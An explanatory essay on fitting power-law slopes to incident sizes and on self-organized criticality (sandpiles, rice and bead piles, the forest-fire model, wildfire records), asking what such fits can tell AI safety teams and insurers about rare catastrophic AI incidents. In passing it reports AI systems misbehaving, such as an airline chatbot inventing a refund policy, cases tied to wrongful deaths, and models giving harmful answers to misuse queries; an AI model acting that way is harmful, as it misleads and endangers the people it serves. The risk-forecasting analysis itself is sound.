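# Power-law size statistics and self-organized criticality applied to AI incidents: what a fitted slope can and cannot show

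## What a size-frequency slope is and what a safety team would use it for

A size-frequency distribution is a count of how often events of each size occur. For wars, solar flares, earthquakes and many other phenomena, small events are common and large ones rare. Frequency often falls so regularly with size that a plot of one against the other, with both axes logarithmic, is close to a straight line. The steepness of that line is the size-frequency slope. Seismologists use such slopes to estimate how often a region will have an earthquake larger than any in its records.

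AI safety teams face a similar problem. Their records hold many small failures and few or no catastrophic ones, yet they most want to know the rate of the catastrophic ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for instance, covers a record of autonomous-vehicle incidents in which 96% of the entries are rated negligible or minor and only three are rated "substantial". If the small failures lie on a line, a team could in principle extend the line to estimate the frequency of failures larger than any seen so far. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, also treats the question as one of modeling risks in which rare extremes outweigh everything else.

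Insurers have the most immediate use for the slope. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that rare, severe losses could make up most of the expected cost of insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), and that insurers would then need far larger reserves. Cyber insurance already has a precedent. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) collected more than 150 multi-victim cyber events from insurance claims for 2020–2024. Only four were catastrophes on the scale of a billion dollars, so they used the slope of the whole set to estimate how often much worse events will occur.

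Definitions of an AI incident vary. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, include any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important causal part. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* limits "incident" to actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. These differences matter for fitting a slope because a near miss has no actual loss to plot on the size axis.

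### Drawing the plot and reading it

In an invented record of 1,111 incidents, with size measured in dollars lost, a thousand cost between $100 and $1,000, a hundred between $1,000 and $10,000, ten between $10,000 and $100,000, and one between $100,000 and $1 million. On ordinary axes, the first column is so tall that the others are hard to see. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, the count drops one step for every step to the right, so the points lie on a line with a slope of −1.

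Dividing each count by the width of its band gives the number of incidents per dollar. A thousand incidents over a $900 range is about 1.1 per dollar, and a hundred over a $9,000 range is about 0.011 per dollar. This density falls a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in size, so the same data give a slope of −2. Another option is to plot the number of incidents at least as large as each size. All 1,111 cost $100 or more, 111 cost $1,000 or more, and 11 cost $10,000 or more, so the slope is again roughly −1.

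None of these plots is wrong, but a slope means nothing until one knows which of them it came from. The way to keep them straight is to define the exponent once, from the density. A quantity x follows a power law with exponent α if its probability density is

p(x) = ((α − 1)/xmin) · (x/xmin)^−α, for x at or above xmin.

Here xmin is the tail threshold, the size above which the analyst fits the power law. A threshold is necessary because the formula blows up as x approaches zero, and because, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, point out, few real phenomena follow a power law at all sizes. The fraction in front makes the probabilities add up to one, which they can do only if α is greater than 1. Summing the density from x upward gives the exceedance form, the share of tail events at least as large as x:

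P(x) = (x/xmin)^−(α−1).

The exceedance slope is −(α−1) rather than −α because integrating the density raises the power by one. Raw counts in logarithmic bins have the same slope because each bin's width is proportional to x, which gives the count an extra factor of x.

| What the vertical axis shows | Slope of the line | If α = 2 | If α = 2.5 | To recover α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events per unit of size (equal-width bins, or log bins divided by their width) | −α | −2 | −2.5 | Drop the minus sign |
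| Raw count in each logarithmic bin | −(α−1) | −1 | −1.5 | Drop the minus sign, add 1 |
| Share of events at least as large as x | −(α−1) | −1 | −1.5 | Drop the minus sign, add 1 |

In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and plotted them in several ways. With equal-width bins, a straight line fitted by least squares gave 2.26, because the bins at the right-hand end held few numbers or none, which made the plot ragged there. Newman prefers the cumulative plot for display because it needs no bins and discards no data.

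Confusing the conventions has led researchers to wrong conclusions. *On Estimating the Exponent of Power-Law Frequency Distributions*, by White, Enquist and Green, describes a 2006 ecology paper that compared observed body sizes with a theoretical prediction and reported a match. The paper had used raw counts in logarithmic bins without correcting the exponent by one. With the correction, the data refuted the theory. Similar errors still occur. Henderson and colleagues state the exceedance slope correctly as −(α−1), with α = 1.74, but then print the effect of a tenfold increase in size as 10^−1.74. They go on to use about 0.18, which is 10^−0.74, so the misprint doesn't affect their result. Notation adds to the confusion because some papers, including *Seeing through noise in power laws* (Lin and Newberry, 2023), use α for the exceedance exponent, which is one less than the α defined here.

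In the exceedance form, raising the size threshold tenfold makes events 10^(α−1) times rarer, where α is the exponent. That factor is 10 at α = 2, about 32 at α = 2.5, and 100 at α = 3. For the cyber events, with α = 1.74, it is only 5.5. The factor is the same at every scale, so frequency falls by the same proportion from $100 to $1,000 as from $1 million to $10 million. Newman shows that only the power law has this property. It makes the slope tempting as a forecasting tool, because one number learned from small events would then hold for large ones too.

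### Why averages of past losses mislead

The average loss in the invented record is about $920. If sizes inside each band follow the same α = 2 law, every band contributes about $256,000 to the total, because incidents that are ten times rarer cost ten times as much. The law also extends beyond the record's $1 million limit. In the next band, from $1 million to $10 million, the expected number of incidents is 0.1, at an average cost of around $2.6 million, which adds another $256,000 of expected loss. Each higher band adds the same amount, without end, so the power law has an infinite mean.

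When α is above 2, each tenfold band of sizes contributes less to the mean than the band below it, and the mean converges to xmin · (α−1)/(α−2). This is three times the threshold xmin at α = 2.5 and eleven times at α = 2.1. When α is below 2, each band contributes more than the one below it, about 1.8 times as much at α = 1.74.

Any actual record still has a finite average, but that average is a poor guide to the next record. One more incident of $2.5 million would raise the average in the example from $920 to about $3,200. The largest of n events typically grows as n^(1/(α−1)), so at α = 1.74, a record with ten times as many events typically has a largest event about 22 times as large and an average more than twice as large. A team that budgets on its average past loss will usually set aside too little until a year when the average jumps.

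When α is between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, because squaring the sizes gives the largest events even more weight. Averages still converge, but slowly. At α = 2.5, the typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of incidents instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many incidents instead of four. Clauset and colleagues give 2 to 3 as the typical range of exponents, and Newman reports 2.30 for the populations of US cities and 2.22 for telephone calls received. Newman's exponents for wars (1.80) and solar flares (1.83) are below 2, where the mean is infinite. Even when the mean is finite, a few events can account for most of the total. At α = 2.1, the largest 1% account for about two-thirds of it.

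The mean and variance are infinite only because the formula allows events of any size. Real losses are limited by what exists to be destroyed, so real distributions have an upper cutoff, a size beyond which events become rarer than the power law predicts. People's reactions can lower that cutoff. Henderson and colleagues recall that during the NotPetya malware attack, companies that had not yet been infected began switching off their computers as word spread. With a cutoff, the mean and variance are finite, but their values depend on where the cutoff lies. At α = 1.74, the mean is about 14 times the threshold if sizes stop at a thousand times the threshold, and about 100 times if they stop at a million times. Small incidents alone give almost no information about which cutoff is right.

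### The rate of events and the shape of the tail

Suppose the 1,111 incidents took a year to accumulate. At α = 2 an incident of $1 million or more should then occur about once in nine years. If they took a month, it should occur about once in nine months. The plot and its slope are identical in the two cases. A forecast needs two quantities, and they multiply:

events per year of size x or more = (tail events per year) × (x/xmin)^−(α−1).

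A tail event is any recorded event at or above the tail threshold. The slope gives only the shape of the tail. The rate of tail events has to come from counting them, and for AI systems the count depends heavily on exposure, the amount of use during which incidents can occur.

Henderson and colleagues calculate the yearly number of events above their threshold separately from the share of those events that would exceed some multiple of the largest one in their data, the MOVEit breach, and then multiply the two. They estimate that an event a hundred times the size of MOVEit would occur once in 206 years on average. The standard deviation across their 10,000 resamplings of the data was 621 years, three times the estimate, so the figure is better read as "probably centuries" than as a precise interval.

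For AI, incidents per unit of use may be falling while the worst incidents become more severe. Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, which implies that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They caution that the data are noisy and that the indices combine very different things. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy to lawsuits over wrongful deaths. A team that watched only incidents per unit of use would see improvement and miss both the rise in total incidents and the apparent rise in severity.

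An error in the fitted slope also has a larger effect on predicted rates the further the fit is extrapolated. In an earthquake catalog, Lin and Newberry found that allowing for the rounding of magnitudes changed the density exponent from 1.84 to 1.77. That correction nearly doubled the predicted rate of quakes larger than the largest on record, which was about four powers of ten above their threshold.

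### What the inference requires

Getting from a list of small incidents to the frequency of destructive ones takes four conditions, and AI records strain every one of them.

Size has to be measured on a scale where "ten times larger" is meaningful, such as dollars, files deleted or people hurt. Severity ratings do not qualify. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the one-to-five scores in the MIT AI Incident Tracker as ordinal, meaning that a four is worse than a two but not necessarily twice as bad. A slope fitted to such scores would change if the categories were numbered differently. Substitute measures are possible but imprecise. Henderson and colleagues lacked reliable dollar losses, because insurers don't see losses below the deductible or above the policy limit. They counted victim organizations instead, and one of their four known catastrophes ranked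 only seventh by that count.

The record also has to be complete above the threshold, or at least equally incomplete at every size. The OECD monitor draws on news reports, which the OECD acknowledges probably capture only a subset of incidents worldwide. Missing incidents lower the estimated rate, and if small ones are missing more often than large ones, the slope is wrong too.

The process that generates incidents must also stay the same, both while the record accumulates and over the period of the forecast. Trout and colleagues doubt that it does. Actuarial extrapolation needs loss distributions that are stable or change slowly, and they estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) openly assumes this stability. The study measured how likely each of a few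 hundred test queries was to draw a harmful answer from a model, then extrapolated to the most dangerous query among tens of thousands. When it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But both sets of queries came from the same source, and queries from real users and attackers may not. The method also forecasts only how probable a failure is, not how much damage it does.

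Last, the power law has to hold for events larger than any in the data. Jones and colleagues could check their extrapolation over at most three powers of ten, and a team asking about catastrophes can't check theirs at all. Clauset and colleagues argue that a team can establish at most that its data are consistent with a power law. The data may be equally consistent with other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve and very large events are much rarer. Henderson and colleagues found that the lognormal fitted their cyber events very slightly but not significantly better, and they kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. For AI, a power law could instead underestimate the largest losses. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single shared fault could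 produce a kind of loss that no collection of small, separate failures would foreshadow.

To justify extending the line, a safety team would need a mechanism, some reason to think that small and large incidents are the same kind of event stopped at different points. The best-known candidate is self-organized criticality, the tendency of some slowly driven systems to settle, without tuning, into a state where a small push can set off an event of any size.

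## The sandpile model and the claims of self-organized criticality

Self-organized criticality was first proposed to explain two patterns common in nature: fractals, which are shapes that look alike at every magnification, and 1/f noise, a slow, irregular fluctuation seen in electrical resistors and in the flow of the Nile. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) suggested that both come from systems that evolve on their own to a state where disturbances of every size occur. They illustrated the idea with a simple computer model now known as the sandpile.

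### The rules and a small example

The model is a square grid in which each site holds some number of grains. Grains fall one at a time on randomly chosen sites. A site that reaches four grains topples, losing four and giving one to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that reaches four then topples too. Sites at the edge have fewer than four neighbours, so when they topple, one grain (two at a corner) drops off the grid. The next grain falls only when every site holds three or fewer. An avalanche is all the topplings that one grain sets off.

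A 3×3 grid with three grains on every site shows how much can follow from one grain. Suppose it lands in the centre:

```
3 3 3      3 4 3      5 0 5      1 3 1
3 4 3  →   4 0 4  →   0 4 0  →   3 0 3
3 3 3      3 4 3      5 0 5      1 3 1
```

The centre topples and raises its four neighbours to four grains each. Those neighbours topple, sending four grains off the grid and refilling the centre. Then the corners and the centre topple, and eight more grains leave. In all, sites topple ten times and the grid loses 12 of its 28 grains.

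A second grain in the centre does nothing, because that site now holds one grain. The third and fourth also do nothing, but the fifth sets off six topplings. The five additions were identical and had different effects only because the grid had changed in between. Chance affects only where a grain lands, so the avalanche can be worked out in advance from the landing site and the height of every site, but not from the falling grain alone.

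### How the pile reaches a critical state

"Critical" is a term from the physics of phase transitions. A heated magnet loses its magnetism at a particular temperature, and its fluctuations have no typical size at exactly that temperature. An experimenter normally has to set the temperature precisely to see this. The corresponding quantity in the sandpile is the average number of grains per site, which no one sets.

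*25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) describes the feedback thought to regulate the average number of grains per site. Avalanches die out early when the average is low, so few grains reach the edge and the pile fills up, but when the average is high they run to the edge and shed grains. The single avalanche in the 3×3 example cut the average from 3.1 grains per site to 1.8. Over time the pile settles at a level where, on average, one grain leaves for each one added. The average varies less around that level on larger grids.

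On a very large grid the level is exactly 17/8, or 2.125 grains per site, well below the maximum of three, so not every site in a critical pile is about to topple. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld pointed out that a pile with every site about to topple could not last, because any push would spread through the whole grid and destroy the arrangement, as it does in the example.

The evidence that the pile needs no tuning comes from simulation. In *Self-organized criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) started some 50×50 grids flat and others heavily overloaded, and the resulting distributions of avalanche sizes were indistinguishable. They also cut 10% of the links between neighbouring sites on a smaller grid and detected no change in the slope.

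Because a site topples only when it reaches four grains, it can store up to three, and a grain that arrives later can release those already there. Grains leave the grid only at the edge, since a toppling elsewhere just moves them between sites. On a grid with no exit, added grains would eventually bring the average above three per site, and the toppling would never stop.

Grains also have to be added slowly enough that each avalanche ends before the next grain falls. Otherwise avalanches merge, and the effect of a single grain can't be identified. *Self-organised dynamics beyond scaling of avalanches* (2024) reports simulations in which somewhat faster driving, meaning adding grains at a higher rate, changed the exponents only slightly. Beyond a critical rate, the power law disappeared and the overloaded pile released abnormally large avalanches. Some physicists have objected that waiting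 for each avalanche to end is itself a kind of tuning, because it holds the driving rate near zero.

Watkins and colleagues hypothesize that three ingredients are enough to produce self-organized criticality: threshold-like interactions, activity that comes in avalanches, and driving much slower than relaxation. They worry that the list is incomplete, partly because the forest-fire model, another well-known candidate, turned out not to scale properly.

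### Why the largest avalanche depends on the grid

No real grid produces avalanches of unlimited size. In the 1988 simulations, the line on the log-log plot began to bend at a size of about 70 on a 20×20 grid and about 200 on a 50×50 grid. The bend is the upper cutoff, and it moves outward as the grid grows. Physicists call this finite-size scaling. In its usual form, the density of avalanches of size s on a grid with sides of length L is

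P(s, L) = s^−α · f(s/L^D).

The function f stays roughly constant while s is well below L^D, then drops quickly. D determines how fast the cutoff grows with grid size, so at D = 2, doubling the side of the grid quadruples the cutoff. Researchers test the formula by rescaling the curves from grids of different sizes and checking whether they coincide.

Comparing systems of different sizes distinguishes two kinds of bend that look the same on a single plot. If the cutoff grows with the system, only the system's size was limiting the events. If the cutoff stays the same, the process has a characteristic size of its own, and a larger system will not produce larger events.

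The average avalanche also grows with the grid. On average, one grain must leave for each grain added, and grains move with no preferred direction. A random walker takes a number of steps proportional to L² to leave a grid of side L, so the average number of topplings also grows as L². The mean depends on the cutoff, as it does for any power law with α below 2. Someone who studied only small grids could measure the slope correctly and still badly underestimate both the average and the largest avalanche on a large grid.

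### The disputed exponent

Bak and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.98 in 1987, from a 50×50 grid. An exponent that low is possible only because the grid imposes an upper cutoff, and larger grids have given higher values. Lübeck and Usadel simulated grids of up to 4,096 sites on a side in *Numerical Determination of the Avalanche Exponents of the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld Model*. They fitted an exponent on each grid and extrapolated to an infinite grid, which gave 1.247 for the number of topplings. A second method, meant to remove the effect of grid size directly, gave 1.293 from the same simulations.

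They preferred the second figure because the first depended heavily on the range of sizes included in the fit. Small changes in that range moved each fitted exponent by about 0.01 and the extrapolated one by about 0.06. Larger grids reduce the error slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the grid's side length. Increasing the side from 64 sites to 4,096 only halves the error.

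The answer also depends on what counts as size. The avalanche in the 3×3 example had ten topplings but covered nine sites, because the centre toppled twice. In large avalanches, many sites topple repeatedly. In *Multifractal Scaling in the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld Sandpile and Edge Events*, Tebaldi, De Menech and Stella analysed up to 100 million avalanches and found that the number of distinct sites follows finite-size scaling well, with α = 6/5 and a cutoff proportional to L². The number of topplings does not follow finite-size scaling, since no single D describes how its cutoff grows, largely because of the rare avalanches that reach the edge.

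An avalanche is easier to analyse as a series of waves. Each time the starting site topples, it sets off a wave of topplings that ends before that site topples again. The example had two waves, one of nine topplings and one of a single toppling. According to *Scaling of waves in the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld sandpile model*, single waves scale simply. Whole avalanches are harder to analyse because successive waves influence one another. A well-known theoretical prediction of α = 5/4 for the number of distinct sites toppled assumed that each wave lies inside the one before. Bou-Rabee (2026) notes in *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* that simulations show this assumption often fails.

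Estimates for distinct sites therefore run from 6/5 to Lübeck and Usadel's value of about 1.33. Avalanches a thousand times larger are four times rarer under the lower estimate and ten times rarer under the higher one. The correct value is still an open question. Szczepaniak and Malarz (2026), in *Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld model for various topologies and ranges of interaction*, found 1.208 ± 0.039 regardless of the grid's layout. *Avalanche activity noises in sandpile models* (2025) repeats that avalanche sizes in the original model do not follow finite-size scaling.

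Mathematicians have proved far less about the sandpile model than simulations suggest. Bou-Rabee, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 models, proved only in October 2026 that an avalanche on an infinite two-dimensional grid is certain to end. The proof also gives an upper bound on how often avalanches spread beyond a given distance, but that bound falls far more slowly than the predicted power law. Mathematicians have determined exponents in five or more dimensions, and a team recently announced them for three, but there is no such result for two dimensions, the original case.

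Watkins and colleagues regard the Manna model, in which a toppling site sends its grains to randomly chosen neighbours, as a much better example of self-organized criticality than the original sandpile. The Manna model scales cleanly, and its exponents do not depend on the details of the grid. But specialists have disagreed for decades about the slope for the original sandpile, even though its rules are fully known and its records are practically unlimited. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get an exact exponent from real data.

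### What the theory implies about large events

If a system is in a self-organized critical state, its large events need no special cause. In the sandpile model, an added grain can set off a small avalanche or one that covers half the grid. The same rule produces both, and they differ only in how long the chain of topplings continues. That would justify using a line fitted to small incidents to estimate the frequency of large ones, up to the cutoff.

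The theory also implies that individual events are hard to predict. Bak argued that the Earth's crust is in essentially the same state before a large earthquake as before a small one, so the start of a quake gives no indication of its final size. On this view, one can forecast how often events of each size will occur, but not which trigger will cause the next large one. Investigators who looked only at the trigger would miss what made the event large, and removing that trigger would leave the system in a state where another could set off a large event.

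Later work found that large avalanches are partly predictable. Watkins and colleagues explain that a large avalanche uses up what the pile has stored, so another is less likely to follow immediately. *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles* (2025) studied piles in which grains move only one way, and showed that the time since the last large avalanche gives some warning of the next. In one family of pile shapes, this remains true however large the pile becomes. Bak reached the opposite conclusion about earthquakes, arguing that because they cluster, a long quiet period suggests that the quiet will continue. A forecaster would have to learn which pattern applies from the system's own record, because criticality does not determine it.

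### Experiments with sand, rice and steel beads

Real sand mostly does not behave like the model. *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017) describes experiments in which large avalanches came at fairly regular intervals, with little activity in between. A power law could be fitted to data from small piles over a limited range, but the fit broke down as the piles grew. This happens because of inertia: rolling grains pick up speed, scour the surface and carry away enough sand to leave the slope well below the angle at which it would slide again. The pile then has to rebuild before the next large avalanche.

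This is a reason for caution about extrapolation. A physicist with only a small sandpile could have fitted a line that matched the data reasonably well and extended it to larger piles, where the pattern was different.

Long-grain rice works better because the grains pack together and resist rolling, which suppresses the inertia. A group in Oslo dropped rice slowly onto a pile and measured the energy each avalanche released. *Energy avalanches in a rice-pile model* recounts that the distribution was flat for small avalanches and then followed a power law with α of about 2.0. A computer model built to imitate the experiment reproduced the flat part but gave an α of 1.53 for the tail. *Transition to Self-Organized Criticality in a Rice-Pile Model* reports that with rounder rice, large avalanches were rarer than a power law would predict.

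Aegerter, Günther and Wijngaarden, in *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality*, tested finite-size scaling on a rice pile a metre wide. They photographed its surface every 30 seconds and calculated how many grains had moved between pictures. The sizes followed a power law over about three powers of ten, with α = 1.21, and the cutoff grew as L^1.99, where L is the width of the area analysed. The result is among the best laboratory evidence for self-organized criticality, but it has weaknesses. About 1,500 grains fell between pictures, so a recorded avalanche could combine several. The team also varied L within one pile instead of using separate piles of different widths, though they found that this method gave the same exponents on a simulated pile.

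A more recent experiment raises doubts about applying a slope measured in one system to another. Duplat, Douin and colleagues (2026), in *OFC-like Behavior in Experimental Granular Piles*, dropped more than 55,000 steel beads, one by one, onto a pile between two glass plates and counted how many beads moved each time. They then roughened the beads with acid, which raised the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.4. When they repeated the experiment, the exponent rose from 1.58 to 1.83. Avalanches ten times larger were about four times rarer with smooth beads and about seven times rarer with rough ones. In standard theory, such exponents should not depend on details like friction. Greater energy loss should also lower the cutoff, but it stayed at roughly a quarter of the beads in the pile.

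In real piles too, the size distribution depends on how avalanches are measured. *On the interpretation of "off the edge" avalanches* compared the number of beads that moved within a pile with the number that fell off it, and the two distributions differed.

An earlier experiment, *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008), had found detectable changes in a pile's internal structure before large avalanches. Duplat and colleagues trained an algorithm on measurements of their bead piles' height and packing to predict whether the next avalanche would move more than 100 beads. On test sets with equal numbers of large and small avalanches, its predictions were correct 60% of the time for smooth beads and 56% for rough ones. They take this better-than-chance accuracy as a sign that the piles drift toward and away from the critical point rather than staying at it.

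The algorithm would be useless as a warning system because large avalanches are rare. If one avalanche in twenty were large, and the algorithm were right 57% of the time for large and small avalanches alike, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

### What a power law says about its cause

Supporters and critics of self-organized criticality have often argued about different claims. Watkins and colleagues identify a core claim that some natural systems tune themselves to a phase transition. Broader claims grew around it: that this process causes all fractals, that it causes all power laws, and even that it explains why small accidents change the course of history. Bak encouraged some of these broader claims. In a 1989 paper, he and Kan Chen stated without qualification that fractals in nature originate from self-organized critical processes.

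The review rejects the claims about all fractals and all power laws, and says researchers have long known they are wrong. It defends the core claim with reservations. Computer models such as Manna's confirm that self-tuning is possible. As of 2015, the review found no unambiguous evidence of it outside computer models, though it considered earthquakes, solar flares and rainfall plausible cases. By then, 1/f noise, which the theory was originally meant to explain, was little discussed.

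A straight line on a log-log plot cannot establish whether a system is self-organized critical, because many unrelated processes also produce power laws. The review's examples include the fragments of shattered frozen potatoes, the craters of the Moon and the queues in British pubs, none of which has any obvious connection with avalanches. Even some sandpile models in which grains move only downhill have power-law avalanche sizes without the long-range spatial correlations that define a critical state.

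Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld originally set out to explain long-range correlations in space and time. In a critical system, what happens at one place is linked to what happens far away and much later, and the link weakens only as a power of distance or time. These correlations are difficult to measure, so researchers used event sizes, which are easy to count, as a stand-in. Watkins and colleagues complain that much of the literature went on to treat event sizes as if they were the correlations themselves.

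Better evidence would come from observing a system under different conditions. A self-organized critical system should return to the same state after someone overloads or empties it. The cutoff in its event sizes should grow with the size of the system, and disturbances in one part should be correlated with disturbances in distant parts. A list of AI incidents and their dollar losses records none of this, so even a perfect power law in the losses would leave the mechanism unknown.

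## Forest fires: the model and the fire records

Wildfires offer a better test of the theory than sand does because there is both a simple model of them and a long record of real ones. In *Forest fires* (1998), Malamud, Morein and Turcotte reported that the model and the records look alike on a log-log plot. They concluded that one can quantify the risk of large fires from the sizes of small and medium ones, as seismologists routinely do for earthquakes. A safety team makes the same inference when it extends a line through its small incidents to estimate the risk of large ones.

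### The model's rules

Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl published the standard version of the model in 1992. Each site on a square grid is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. Four rules apply at every time step:

1. A burning tree leaves an empty site.
2. A tree catches fire if one of its nearest neighbours is burning.
3. A tree grows on an empty site with probability p.
4. Lightning ignites a tree that has no burning neighbour with a much smaller probability, f.

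When lightning hits a tree, most simulations remove the whole grove at once, meaning that tree and all the trees connected to it, because fire spreads much faster than trees grow. The size of a fire is the number of trees it burns.

Only the ratio p/f matters. It is the average number of attempts to grow a tree, anywhere on the grid, between one lightning strike and the next. An attempt succeeds only on an empty site, so if trees occupy a share ρ of the sites, (1−ρ)·p/f new trees appear between strikes. Over the long run each strike must burn as many trees as have grown since the last one. But only a share ρ of strikes hit a tree, which gives

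average fire = ((1−ρ)/ρ) · (p/f).

The tree densities in this table come from simulations in *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, by Pruessner and Jensen. The other columns follow from the formula.

| Growth attempts per lightning strike (p/f) | Share of sites with trees | Average fire (trees) | Trees burned per 1,000 growth attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 38.0% | 204 | 620 |
| 1,000 | 39.8% | 1,515 | 602 |
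| 8,000 | 40.4% | 11,800 | 596 |
| 64,000 | 40.8% | 93,000 | 592 |

Large fires need long gaps between lightning strikes because groves take time to merge. If a single empty site separates a grove of 300 trees from one of 400, a new tree there joins them into a grove of 701, and one strike can burn all of it. Frequent lightning would probably have burned one of them before they joined. As in the sandpile, small and large events have the same trigger, and their size depends on how far the system has built up.

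In the sandpile model, a site with too many grains topples by itself, but in the forest-fire model, a dense forest doesn't burn until lightning happens to hit it. Grassberger points out in *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model* that patches of forest can therefore grow far denser than they need to be for fire to cross them.

### Whether the model is critical

Drossel and Schwabl presented the model as self-organized critical, and repeated the claim with Siegfried Clar in *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality* (1996). The forest was supposed to reach the critical state as p/f became very large. Simulations in the 1990s seemed to agree, and gave fire sizes an exponent α of about 1.15. (Physicists usually quote 2.15, which is the exponent for groves. Lightning hits a grove with a probability proportional to its size, so the exponent for fires is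 one lower.)

Two much larger sets of simulations in 2002 contradicted this picture. Grassberger used grids of up to 65,536 sites on a side, with p/f as high as 256,000 and between nine million and a billion fires per run. The results matched earlier ones wherever the two overlapped, but the supposed scaling laws failed beyond that range. The middle of the size distribution gave α = 1.19. Near the upper cutoff, the curve rose into a bump, and the peaks of the bumps for different values of p/f lay along a line with α = 1.11. The bump became more prominent as p/f increased, so larger simulations would not remove it. Extending a line fitted to the middle of the curve would have predicted too few fires near the cutoff.

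The tree density did not settle either. Grassberger measured 41.1% at the highest p/f, above the 40.8% limit that earlier work had extrapolated, and the density was still rising. Grassberger conjectured that it eventually reaches 59.3%, the density at which randomly placed trees first form a grove that spans the grid. A very rough extrapolation suggests this would take a p/f of around 10^40, which no computer could simulate.

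Pruessner and Jensen reached a similar conclusion by trying to rescale the curves for different values of p/f so that they lay on top of one another, as finite-size scaling does for sandpiles of different sizes. No single rescaling worked, because the bump moved outward roughly as (p/f)^1.2 and the dip before it only as (p/f)^0.95. The shape of the curve alone was enough to work out p/f, whereas a critical system should look the same at every scale. They concluded that the model "is not critical in the sense of simple scaling", though it does produce approximate power laws over limited ranges.

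Grassberger attributes much of this to patchiness. The forest breaks up into patches, most of them either too sparse to carry a fire or much denser than fire needs to spread. Because the patches come in many sizes, so do the fires. On this account, the approximate power law comes at least partly from the mix of patches rather than from a forest at the critical density, where fire can just spread. Pruessner and Jensen suspect that the mismatch between the bump and the dip comes from the burning rule, which makes larger groves more likely to be hit. When they altered the model so that the largest grove was always removed, the mismatch remained. They suggest that any rule favouring the largest grove would produce it.

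A 2009 review of such models, *Self-organization without conservation*, stated that the forest-fire model's steady state is not critical. Palmieri and Jensen (2020), in *The Forest Fire Model*, accept that its scaling is peculiar but consider this an asset, because they see similar behaviour in data on rainfall and brain activity. Their argument defends the model's usefulness but does not rebut the evidence from the 2002 simulations against the original claim that the model is critical.

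Grassberger concluded that some of the power laws reported in nature may be spurious too: "Log-log plots have a notorious tendency to suggest linear curves." The simulations also took a long time to settle, and fires were too large until they did. Grassberger discarded at least the first million strikes of each run, and suspected that earlier researchers had discarded too few because the average density looked steady long before the largest fires did.

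### What the fire records show

Malamud and colleagues used records from Alaskan forests, the western United States and the Australian Capital Territory, including reconstructions of fires from long before modern record-keeping. They fitted power laws over many powers of ten, with α between about 1.3 and 1.5, which makes fires a thousand times larger 8 to 32 times rarer. In the model, α is between 1.1 and 1.2, and such fires are only two to four times rarer. The model and the records both gave roughly straight lines, but with different slopes.

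Clauset and colleagues later formally tested the power law on 203,785 fires that burned on US federal land between 1986 and 1996. The best-fitting power law covered only the 521 fires of at least 6,324 acres, about a quarter of 1% of the record, and its exponent α was 2.2 ± 0.3. The p-value was 0.05, meaning that if the sizes followed the fitted law, chance alone would produce a fit at least this poor about 5% of the time. They rejected the power law because the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1. A power law with an exponential cutoff fitted clearly better. A lognormal also fitted better, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.08).

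To find even a marginal power law, the procedure had to exclude more than 203,000 small and medium fires below the threshold, which are the fires Malamud and colleagues proposed to forecast from. The slope above the threshold was also much steeper than theirs. At α = 2.2, a fire ten times larger is about 16 times rarer, compared with two or three times rarer in the 1998 fits. The two exponents are not strictly comparable because the records differ, but the gap would be expected if the true curve bends downward. The threshold was poorly determined, with an error of about 3,500 acres either way.

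Records from other regions give similar results, with some variation. For Italian fires, *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) found a pure power law acceptable over less than one power of ten, a range containing just 51 fires. For fires in Mediterranean France, *Spatiotemporal wildfire modeling through point processes with moderate and extreme marks* (2021) reports roughly power-law behaviour among small fires but a faster decline above about 30 hectares. The strongest evidence for a power law comes from Angola. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that it holds there from 60 hectares upward, over more than 3.5 powers of ten, with α of about 1.8, although a lognormal also fits those fires well. For Canada, the same paper found only a short power-law tail, starting at about 12,000 hectares and containing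 very few fires.

The slope also varies within one country. A team that included Malamud examined 88,916 fires on US Forest Service land from 1970 to 2000, divided among 18 regions defined by climate, vegetation and soils. Millington (2007), a co-author, reports in *Characterizing wildfire regimes in the United States* that power laws fitted in all 18 regions but that the exponent changed steadily across the country. Large fires made up a greater share of fires in the west, Scientific American reported. The team suggested that roads and towns in the more populated east break up the forest and stop fires from spreading, but climate and vegetation could also explain the difference. The team used each region's slope to estimate how often a fire of a given size should recur there.

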